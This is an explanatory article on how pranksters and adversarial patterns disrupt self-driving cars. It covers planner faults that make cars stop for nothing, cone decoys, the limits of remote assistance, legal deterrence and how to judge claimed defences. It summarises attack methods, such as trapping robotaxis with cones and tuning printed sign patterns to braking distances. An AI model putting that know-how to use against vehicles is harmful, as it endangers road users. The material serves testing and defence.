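Their program, PlanFuzz, searches for scenes that break an invariant. It takes a moment from a simulated drive, adds objects, and moves any object that violates the conditions to a permitted place. Then it runs the planner and measures how close the code came to stopping the car. For example, if the car needs 2.11 m of width and the code finds 2.40 m, the gap would have to be 29 cm narrower to change the decision. A scene that leaves 2.20 m is closer, so PlanFuzz keeps it and varies it further. Without this guidance, the search took about 4.5 times as long on average. A general-purpose tool that feeds software random inputs found none of the faults in 24 hours.

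PlanFuzz found nine faults in three planners, two from different versions of Apollo and one from Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from ever making a needed lane change, and one could make it brake hard. Wan and colleagues attributed eight faults to overcautious settings or logic and the other to a probable programming bug.

Some of the faults came from misjudging what an object was about to do. At a four-way stop, Apollo listed the vehicles and bicycles that had arrived first and waited for them to leave. A bicycle parked beside the road could get onto the list and keep the car waiting indefinitely.

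### How an empty lane counts as blocked

The simplest fault is in Apollo's lane-width rule, which applies its 0.4 m buffer even to obstacles outside the lane. If there is an object just beyond each edge, the rule takes 0.4 m off both sides:

usable width = lane width − 2 × 0.4 m

A lane 2.9 m wide then leaves 2.1 m for a car 2.11 m wide. The car would fit down the middle with almost 40 cm to spare on each side, but the planner treats the lane as blocked because the remaining width is 1 cm too narrow. Wan and colleagues use the narrowest urban lane, 2.7 m, which leaves 1.9 m. If the road has no other lane, the car stays where it is.

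The Autoware planner they tested kept 1.2 m away from objects, three times as much, so it had the same problem on wider roads. In simulation, it stopped about 10 m before two objects beside an empty lane and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car by hand past two roadside objects in a parking lot and ran Autoware on the recordings. It detected both objects and decided to stop in every frame. The test was open-loop, but it shows the fault doesn't depend on simulated sensor data.

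The car would fit in a 2.7 m lane if the buffer were at most (2.7 − 2.11) / 2, or just under 0.3 m. But the buffer is there to absorb errors. Suppose the object's measured position can be wrong by 15 cm, the car's own position by 10 cm and the steering by another 10 cm. If all three errors bring the car closer to the object, they add up to 35 cm. A 40 cm buffer would still leave a gap of 5 cm, but with a buffer of just under 30 cm the car would hit the object. That would be serious if the object were a person, though it might not matter much if it were a box at the kerb.

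Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the existing settings may already be tuned for safety and that loosening them could make the car less safe. They suggest a buffer that shrinks as the car slows. At 5 km/h, a car braking at 3 m/s² stops in about a third of a metre, not counting reaction time, so a buffer of 0.2 m might be acceptable for passing a box. That would leave 2.3 m of the 2.7 m lane, which is enough. The buffer should probably also depend on the object, since a pedestrian, unlike a box, can step into the lane.

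They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of roadside objects. This looks less useful, because many narrow streets have rubbish bins on both sides on collection day. Even if the car detected a trap, it would still have to work out whether it could fit through.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested old versions of open-source planners and no learned ones. Later testing has not necessarily focused on the same error. *SafePlanner* (2026), for example, describes a tool for finding unsafe decisions, such as ones that lead to collisions or failures to yield. A planner could do well on such a test by stopping too often.

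A learned planner has no 0.4 m constant for an engineer to correct, but it could learn similar behavior from its training data. Planning invariants could still test it, because they apply to a planner's decisions regardless of how it makes them. Wan and colleagues think the network's gradient, which shows how small changes to the scene affect the output, could guide the search. There seems to be little published evidence on how often learned planners stop in a clear lane.

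### Clues that a cone is a decoy

Wan and colleagues deliberately didn't count stopping for an object directly ahead as a fault, which excludes the ring of cones and probably the cone on the hood. Developers don't seem to have published their rules for these cases, so we can only reason about how a car could handle them.

The best clue that the cone is on the hood is its position. The car's software has an exact model of the car's shape. If the cone's whole base is inside the car's outline and at hood height, the cone can't be standing on the road. The software would have to check the whole base, because a child leaning over the bumper would also be partly inside the outline.

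As a second check, the car can reverse a short distance. If it reverses by 20 cm, a cone on the road will be 20 cm farther away, while a cone on the hood will be at the same distance as before. Lidar can easily measure that difference. Reversing is safe only if nobody is behind the car, but unlike creeping forward, it doesn't move the car towards something that might be a real obstacle.

The car needs different clues to judge a ring of cones, because the cones really are on the road. It may have recorded someone placing them, but police officers and road crews also place cones by hand, and an officer at a crash may well take them from the trunk of a car. The lack of roadworks is weak evidence too, as with the open manhole. A crew setting up a closure may also put out the cones before it starts digging.

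The layout may be more informative. Cones at a closure usually guide traffic past something, so they leave drivers a route. A closed ring around a single car leaves no route and protects only the road under the car. An ordinary closure probably wouldn't look like this, although police might box in a car to hold it at a scene.

An adaptive attacker could avoid giving this clue by arranging the cones like an ordinary road closure. The cone on the hood is harder to disguise because it has to rest on the car.

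### Why stopping may still be right

Suppose the car correctly concludes that there is a cone on its hood. The loose cone might cover a sensor or fall into the path of a cyclist when the car brakes.

A rough calculation shows how easily it could fall. Suppose the hood slopes down towards the front by an angle θ of 10°, and the coefficient of friction μ between the cone and the paint is 0.4. With g as the acceleration due to gravity, the cone starts to slide when the car brakes harder than:

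a = g × (μ cos θ − sin θ) / (cos θ + μ sin θ) ≈ 2 m/s²

Moderate braking at 3 m/s² would therefore send the cone off the front of the car. The friction value is a guess, but a car with a cone on its hood would have to avoid ordinary braking as well as emergency stops, so it shouldn't continue the trip. At most, it could move slowly to the kerb to unblock the lane, if its sensors had a clear view and nobody was close by.

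Recognising the cone would still be useful, because the car could immediately call for someone to remove it. If the software detects only that something is blocking the path, it may first wait for the obstacle to move or try several manoeuvres. Suppose that takes 10 minutes and a field worker needs another 20 to arrive. Sending the worker at once would cut the delay from 30 minutes to 20 without changing how the car drives.

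A car surrounded by cones could in principle push one aside at walking pace with little damage to either. But a planner that is allowed to push cones could also drive the car past them into a trench. The car may not be able to detect whether the road beyond the cones is safe, which a person could check by getting out and looking.

| Response | Cone on the hood | Ring of cones | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
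| Wait | Works if someone takes the cone off | Works if someone moves a cone | Traffic builds up behind |
| Creep forward | May get the car out of the lane | Works only through a wide enough gap | Someone may be standing close to the car |
| Reverse | Shows whether the cone moves with the car | Works if the ring is open at the back | Traffic or people may be behind |
| Reroute | No help | No help until the car is out of the ring | Useful mainly for cones across a street ahead |
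| Ask remote staff | They may recognise the prank | They may spot a way out | They can't lift a cone, and may be wrong or slow |
| Send someone | Solves the problem | Solves the problem | Takes the longest |

The car can stay still, ask for advice and have someone sent to it at the same time. A passenger or passer-by could remove the cone in a few seconds, but a company would have good reason not to ask a passenger to step into traffic, especially if the person who placed the cone was still there.

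### What remote staff may do

In February and March 2026, seven companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Most said these staff can only advise the car. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, wrote that its specialists give information or suggestions, and that the truck acts on them only if it finds a safe way to. If nobody answers, the truck is meant to carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

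According to Waymo's letter, its agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting paths round obstacles. The car can reject a suggestion. Waymo says that advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after a request, and that the car usually resolves the question before an agent replies. Some specially trained staff can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but only to get it off a high-speed road and onto the shoulder. Waymo said that nobody had used this tool outside training.

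Tesla allows its staff to do more. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field worker. A remote driver might be able to steer out of a loose ring of cones or get a coned car to the kerb. But remote driving depends much more on a fast and reliable connection, which is one reason Waymo gives for not using it.

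According to Motional's letter, the company's car stops and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. If the car then detects an object in the planned path, it won't proceed, whatever the agent suggests. This is a sensible protection against bad advice, but if the software treats a cone on the hood as an object in the path, an agent who can see that it's a prank still can't get the car moving. Motional says it may send field staff when a problem can't be solved remotely.

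Better planning can reduce the need for help with ordinary obstacles. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, and it credits improvements in changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Because these are shares of all interactions, the figure would have fallen even without any improvement if other kinds of request had become more common. The improvements also wouldn't help a car that had no room to change lanes.

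None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on their responses by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how many cars get stuck or how many of those stops involve decoys.

The report discusses latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the staff, at length. It gives one-way averages of about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Delays this short matter for remote driving but make almost no difference to a stationary car in a ring of cones. How long that car is held up depends on how long it waits for a person to respond and, if necessary, for someone to arrive.

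### How remote help has failed

Remote staff can misjudge a scene. In the video of a Waymo stuck at cones that weren't blocking the road, the car requested remote help twice. Wan and colleagues say that the remote help made the problem worse, and a roadside team had to come out.

In a more serious case, a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board finding cited by Markey's office. The office says this casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is fair, though the office only raises the possibility that latency or the lack of a US driving licence contributed.

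The same kind of mistake could happen with cones. A car can check a suggested path for solid objects, but it can't check a remote worker's answer about what an object means in the same way. If the worker says a row of cones is a prank when it really marks a closure, the lane beyond may look clear to the car's sensors. The worker's answer therefore needs to be as reliable as the software it replaces, and a few camera views may not be enough for that.

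Help can also come too late because many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat junctions with dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes requested confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to congestion. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service earlier.

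A queue like this can grow quickly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. As a hypothetical example, suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds and every car asks for help once every ten minutes. The agents can handle 140 requests a minute, but 300 arrive, so the backlog grows by 160 each minute. After ten minutes, 1,600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take more than 11 minutes to reach an agent. A wait that is "a matter of seconds" on a normal day can therefore become much longer when many cars need help at once.

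A single prankster with cones won't overload a system of this size, but a large protest might, especially during a storm or a power cut. Stuck cars can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford, noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis during the power cut, and that staff might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

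California's new rules may produce better information about these failures. The California DMV announced their approval on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the data companies must report, depending on their permit, includes cases in which a vehicle becomes immobilised. If the reports give the cause and length of each stop, they could show how often decoys work and how long recovery takes.

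The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet or where it operates when public safety requires it, which lets it restrict a company that puts more cars on the road than its staff can rescue. Senator Edward J. Markey's office says he plans a federal bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, for latency and for reporting. A latency standard alone wouldn't limit how long a stuck car waits for a person.

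### Deterring the people who place decoys

The law can discourage people from placing decoys without making the car more likely to drive past cones. A penalty for deliberately trapping a vehicle would also cover every version of the trick, whereas if engineers train cars to recognise a cone on the hood, a prankster can switch to a ring of cones or a parked car.

A law can deter people from blocking self-driving cars only if they know they are breaking it. KQED reported that in 2023 the San Francisco activists would speak to NPR only anonymously because it was unclear whether putting cones on cars was legal. An offence of obstructing a vehicle or a road would also fit cones better than the damage test that the Denver prosecutors applied.

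A robotaxi's cameras may record the offender, which can help with prosecution. But the activists KQED described wore masks and left on e-bikes, and some protesters might welcome the publicity of a court case. Prosecution also takes months, so the company still needs a way to free the stuck car immediately.

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a company with a notice when one of its self-driving cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington. If officers used these notices for cars that block traffic, a company could receive one for a blockage that a prankster caused. That would be unfair if the company had sent help promptly, but reasonable if it had left the car in the road for an hour. Such notices would also be risky if they led companies to make their cars less likely to stop for cones, because other cones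 might be protecting a road crew.

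## Testing whether a defence works outside the laboratory

California's DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can handle construction zones before it lets them back onto the state's freeways. A company that says its cars can discount false obstacles should have to supply evidence too, and a regulator, an insurer or the company's own engineers will have to judge it. A sensible procedure has six steps:

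1. State the deception and what the attacker knows.
2. Measure false stops and missed obstacles together.
3. Test at new places, with new objects and new sensors.
4. Let an attacker adapt to the defence.
5. Run closed-loop tests.
6. Monitor the fleet after release.

### What the claim covers

Nobody can test the claim that a car is "robust to phantoms" without first specifying what the attacker can do, how much he knows about the software and what counts as a failure. For MirrorGuard, Bouferroum and colleagues specify one flat, stationary mirror at the roadside, a single drive past it, and an attacker who may know every setting.

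One sign of a weak claim is that it extends a result for one deception to others. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests end-to-end planners on recorded drives. In one test, a simulated printed patch lowered the most resilient planner's score by only 10.2%, but the same planner was highly vulnerable to an attack that altered the camera image digitally. This suggests that the planner withstood the patch partly because the patch was a weak attack, and that a better patch might do more damage. The digital attack isn't a road hazard in itself, because a person at the roadside can't edit a car's camera images.

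### Both errors at the same settings

The rate of missed obstacles and the rate of false stops are of little use unless both are measured on the same software at the same thresholds. A car could avoid every missed obstacle by stopping for everything, or every false stop by never stopping.

Suppose a defence cuts false stops from 50 in 100 attacks to 5, but raises missed obstacles from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. A test that contained only attacks would show the tenfold drop in false stops but not the increase in missed obstacles. If the car meets 10,000 real obstacles for every attack, the defence prevents about half a false stop per attack but causes two extra missed obstacles, so it does far more harm than good.

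A test without ordinary driving is weak because it can't reveal the second error. *AD²* (2026), a study of camera attacks on end-to-end systems, first measures how each system drives without an attack. It then counts traffic infractions under attack, whereas some earlier work measured only the change in steering angle.

Tests with decoys need a different measure because stopping for a ring of cones may be correct. A test could record how long the car blocks the road and whether the same software still obeys a genuine closure.

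### New places, objects and cars

If engineers randomly split one drive's frames between training and testing, nearly every test frame has a near-duplicate in the training data. A report that gives the number of frames but not the number of sites may have this problem. The test should hold out whole sites, objects and sensor models, since even a new mirror angle defeated some of the learned filters.

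Results may not carry over from one car to another either. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 to find out how general such attacks are.

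The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use a printed pattern to hide a sign from a detector, and designed patterns for each attack using each of two publicly available detectors. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. For each combination, the researchers drove past the sign three times on the roof of a car park. They counted the attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to its driver when it should have.

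The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were tested on detectors that hadn't been used to design them. But one of the two attacks that worked on that car had succeeded less than 20% of the time in its original paper, so the laboratory figures overstated the danger for most of the cars and understated it for one.

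The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all the sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think the success rate may be low partly because many cars keep signs in memory after they disappear from view. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object from memory within three seconds.

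This kind of memory makes hiding a sign even harder and faking one even easier, because the car needs to detect a sign only once. Suppose the car has m separate chances to detect the sign, and the attack works on each with probability f. The chances of success are:

hiding a real sign: f^m

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − f)^m

If an attack has a 50% chance of working on each of five independent tries, it will hide a real sign 3% of the time, because it must work on every try, and create a false one 97% of the time, because it needs to work only once.

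The researchers applied a version of this calculation to two attacks from an earlier paper, both measured on the detector they were designed for. The hiding attack had fooled the detector in about three times as many frames as the false-sign attack, but after the calculation it succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 88% for the false-sign attack. If a car remembers obstacles in the same way, a phantom may need to appear only briefly to cause a false stop.

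That part has been calculated but not tested on commercial cars, where the tests covered only hidden signs. The calculation also treats the chances as independent, so hiding a sign may be easier than the formula predicts.

The results for the individual cars don't fit the memory explanation very well. The one car without this memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the one car that the attacks fooled had it. Four cars are too few to settle the matter, but low speed may also explain the cars' resistance. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, and at that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 m, compared with just over two seconds at 30 mph. If a car gets one chance per second to recognise the sign and the attack works 90% of the time, the sign stays hidden throughout about 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The cars may therefore be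 less resistant on a street than they were in the rooftop tests.

The 6.67% figure is probably low for two reasons. Real cars have memory and other features that a bare detector lacks, so laboratory success probably overstates the danger. Commercial systems are also closed, so outsiders can try only attacks developed on other systems. The figure is good evidence that attacks from the literature don't work on most cars as they stand, but weak evidence about what an attacker could do with a copy of the car's detector, or by buying the car and experimenting on it.

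Secrecy also limits what anyone can learn from the failures. The researchers couldn't determine why one car was so vulnerable, and they don't name it because of their agreement with the manufacturers.

### Letting the attacker adapt

Many published defences failed once attackers designed patterns specifically to beat them. A weak test uses the same attack before and after adding the defence, or gives the attacker far less time and computing power than the defender had. One check is to make the attack extremely strong, for example by letting the pattern cover the whole sign. If the attack's success rate still doesn't rise, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure is little evidence that the defence works.

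An attacker can also adapt to the parts of the car beyond the detector. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) showed this by testing whether hiding a stop sign from the detector makes the car run the sign. They filmed printed signs on a real road, measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes.

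The most effective of the five attacks fooled its detector 71% of the time. But none made the car run the stop sign at ordinary speeds of 25 to 35 mph, because they worked at the wrong distances. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop. One attack had a 53% success rate, but the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the system was tracking the sign in time for the car to brake.

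The researchers then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that affect braking. Against one detector, the success rate rose fairly modestly, from 41% to 62%, but at 35 mph the share of runs in which the car ran the sign rose from 0% to 100%. Across the cases they compared, that share rose by about 70 percentage points. A reader who saw only the original results would have concluded that these attacks didn't matter.

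The original result of zero may also have been too favourable to the car. The simulation dropped detections at random, but a printed pattern tends to cause misses in clusters, and long gaps in detection make a tracker lose the sign.

The zero does not apply to every kind of attack either. An existing attack that hides pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs before any redesign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites another case, in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

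### Following an error to the brakes

Closed-loop tests are expensive, so it helps to work out beforehand how an attack could affect the car's braking. Zhang and colleagues do this in their review by drawing a graph for each attack. The graph traces the attacker's action through the errors it causes in the car's modules to a physical result such as hard braking or a collision.

Each error has a rough rating for properties such as how precisely the attacker controls it, its continuity from frame to frame and how close to the car it appears. Each link has a condition. For example, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames can score no higher than "medium" for continuity, but the tracker may raise that to "high" by filling in the frames where the attack fails. An error can cause hard braking only if it ends up close to the car. Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved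 their disagreements.

The table gives the review's eight findings, with a sign that a test has overlooked each one.

| Finding | Sign of a weak test |
|---|---|
| Combining sensors makes attacks on a single sensor much harder | The test car uses one sensor |
| Weather, light and limited knowledge make attacks less precise | The attacker has perfect information and ideal conditions |
| Some attacks have to last for many frames | The results count single frames |
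| A false or missing object has to be close to the car to cause hard braking or a collision | The results don't give distances |
| Simplified driving software can give misleading results | The researchers joined a few models together and left out the rest of the system |
| Indirect errors, such as a misread sign, do harm only in particular situations | The test uses one carefully chosen scene |
| Tracking and prediction can make a detection error worse | The test ends at the detector |
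| Errors in the car's estimate of its own position can spread to other modules | The simulator gives the car its exact position |

The first six findings mostly explain why attacks fail in practice, and the last two show how a small error can grow. There is little evidence on combining sensors, because researchers had tested sensor fusion against only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation. Fusion would probably stop many of the others, but nobody has measured how many.

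Tests on simplified software can give misleading results. Apollo, for example, uses its learned predictor only when another vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings, and it doesn't predict a path for a parked car. An attack that makes the learned predictor expect a parked car to pull out could therefore succeed in a test of the predictor alone but have no effect on Apollo.

In one demonstration, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track and discarded the old one, which left the car without a predicted path. They inserted the error directly into recorded data, so the demonstration shows a weakness in the software but not that anyone could exploit it on a road. They say real-world tests would be needed to judge whether an attack is feasible.

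Fifteen security researchers also checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each measure, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs are useful for choosing which tests to run but can't provide a failure rate.

### Systems without separate modules

The review sets end-to-end driving aside as an "unusual" design, which is hard to justify when Tesla and Wayve build their systems this way. Its findings may not apply to those systems. For example, we can't assume that a network without a separate tracker will fill the gaps between detections.

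Other researchers have begun to test these systems by how they drive. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tests attacks on driving programs that teams had submitted to a public simulator contest. It recommends a standard leaderboard for such attacks, which would make it harder for developers to test only against attacks their system can withstand.

The results of these tests still depend on which failures they count. In *Off the Rails*, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never made the car leave the road or drive the wrong way, so a test that counted only those two failures would have found no effect. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models that reason in words, found that pushing a car off an already unstable path can hide one failure and introduce another. A test that records only collisions could therefore show an improvement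 under attack if the car leaves the road before it reaches the vehicle it would have hit.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a car passes N independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

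p ≈ 3 / N

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

The approximation doesn't work for very small samples, but the exact equation does. Three trials without a success, as in most of the tests on commercial cars, are compatible with an attack that works up to 63% of the time. In those tests, 42 runs with one car took more than two hours, so 30,000 runs would take over 1,400 hours. Large numbers of trials will have to be simulated, with enough real trials to check that the simulator is accurate.

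The number of test cases needed depends on the claim. Under the earlier assumptions, a classifier for decoy cones would have to mistake fewer than one in ten million genuine cones for decoys. Demonstrating that would take a test on about 30 million genuine cones without a mistake. Miles of road without cones wouldn't count, because the classifier can't make this error there.

The trials also have to be independent. If a developer runs 30,000 trials at 100 junctions, and the outcome depends mostly on the junction, the evidence is closer to what 100 independent trials would provide, and the bound is about 3%. Reports of weak tests give the total number of runs but little information about how the runs differed.

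Even 30,000 varied trials don't limit an adaptive attacker's success rate, because the bound they give applies only to future cases drawn in the same way as the tests, and an attacker doesn't draw cases at random. Suppose one printed pattern in a million defeats the car. A test of 30,000 random patterns has a 97% chance of including none of them. An attacker who finds one by searching on a copy of the detector can use it every time, and it may work on every car with the same software. His success rate could be close to 100% against a car whose measured bound on failures is 1 in 10,000.

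For deliberate deception, the developer should report how much access, time and computing power skilled people had when they tried to beat the defence, and the best result they achieved. This is more informative than thousands of runs of an old attack, although it doesn't give a clear upper bound on how well an attack could do.

### Monitoring after release

Cars on the road will meet objects and tricks that no test included. Before a new filter affects driving, a company can run it in the background on its fleet and record which obstacles it would have ignored. People can then check those cases against later sensor data, which may show whether the obstacle was real. A large fleet could record millions of real traffic cones, which a test track can't supply.

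Once the filter is active, the company should count how often the filter discounts an obstacle, how often it is wrong to do so, and how many real obstacles the cars handle correctly. The company should also look for clusters, because several similar errors at one place may mean that a prankster has found a weakness or that a real closure is confusing every car. Counting only crashes is not enough. Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026 without a collision, so a crash count would have missed the problem.

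The company also needs to decide in advance what will make it switch the filter off, because after an incident it will be tempted to treat each error as a special case.

### Standards and regulators

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues name two safety standards, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, that connect a model's errors with failures of the whole system. They say both standards stress understanding which inputs matter for safety and how particular errors contribute to failures. That supports closed-loop testing, but a developer still has to choose which deceptions to test and what failure rate to accept.

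Safety and security testing could both easily miss decoys. ISO 21448 covers the safety of a vehicle's intended functions, while ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155 cover cybersecurity. Someone who puts a ring of cones around a robotaxi does so deliberately, but without breaking into its computer systems. A company's safety team could regard the cones as an attack while its security team regards them as ordinary traffic equipment, so neither would test them.

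A regulator could avoid this by asking for results on named deceptions, whichever team is responsible for them. The DMV's freeway order already covers both detection and the cars' response. For deliberate deception, the regulator should also have someone outside the company choose the test sites and design the attacks, and keep both secret until the software is final.
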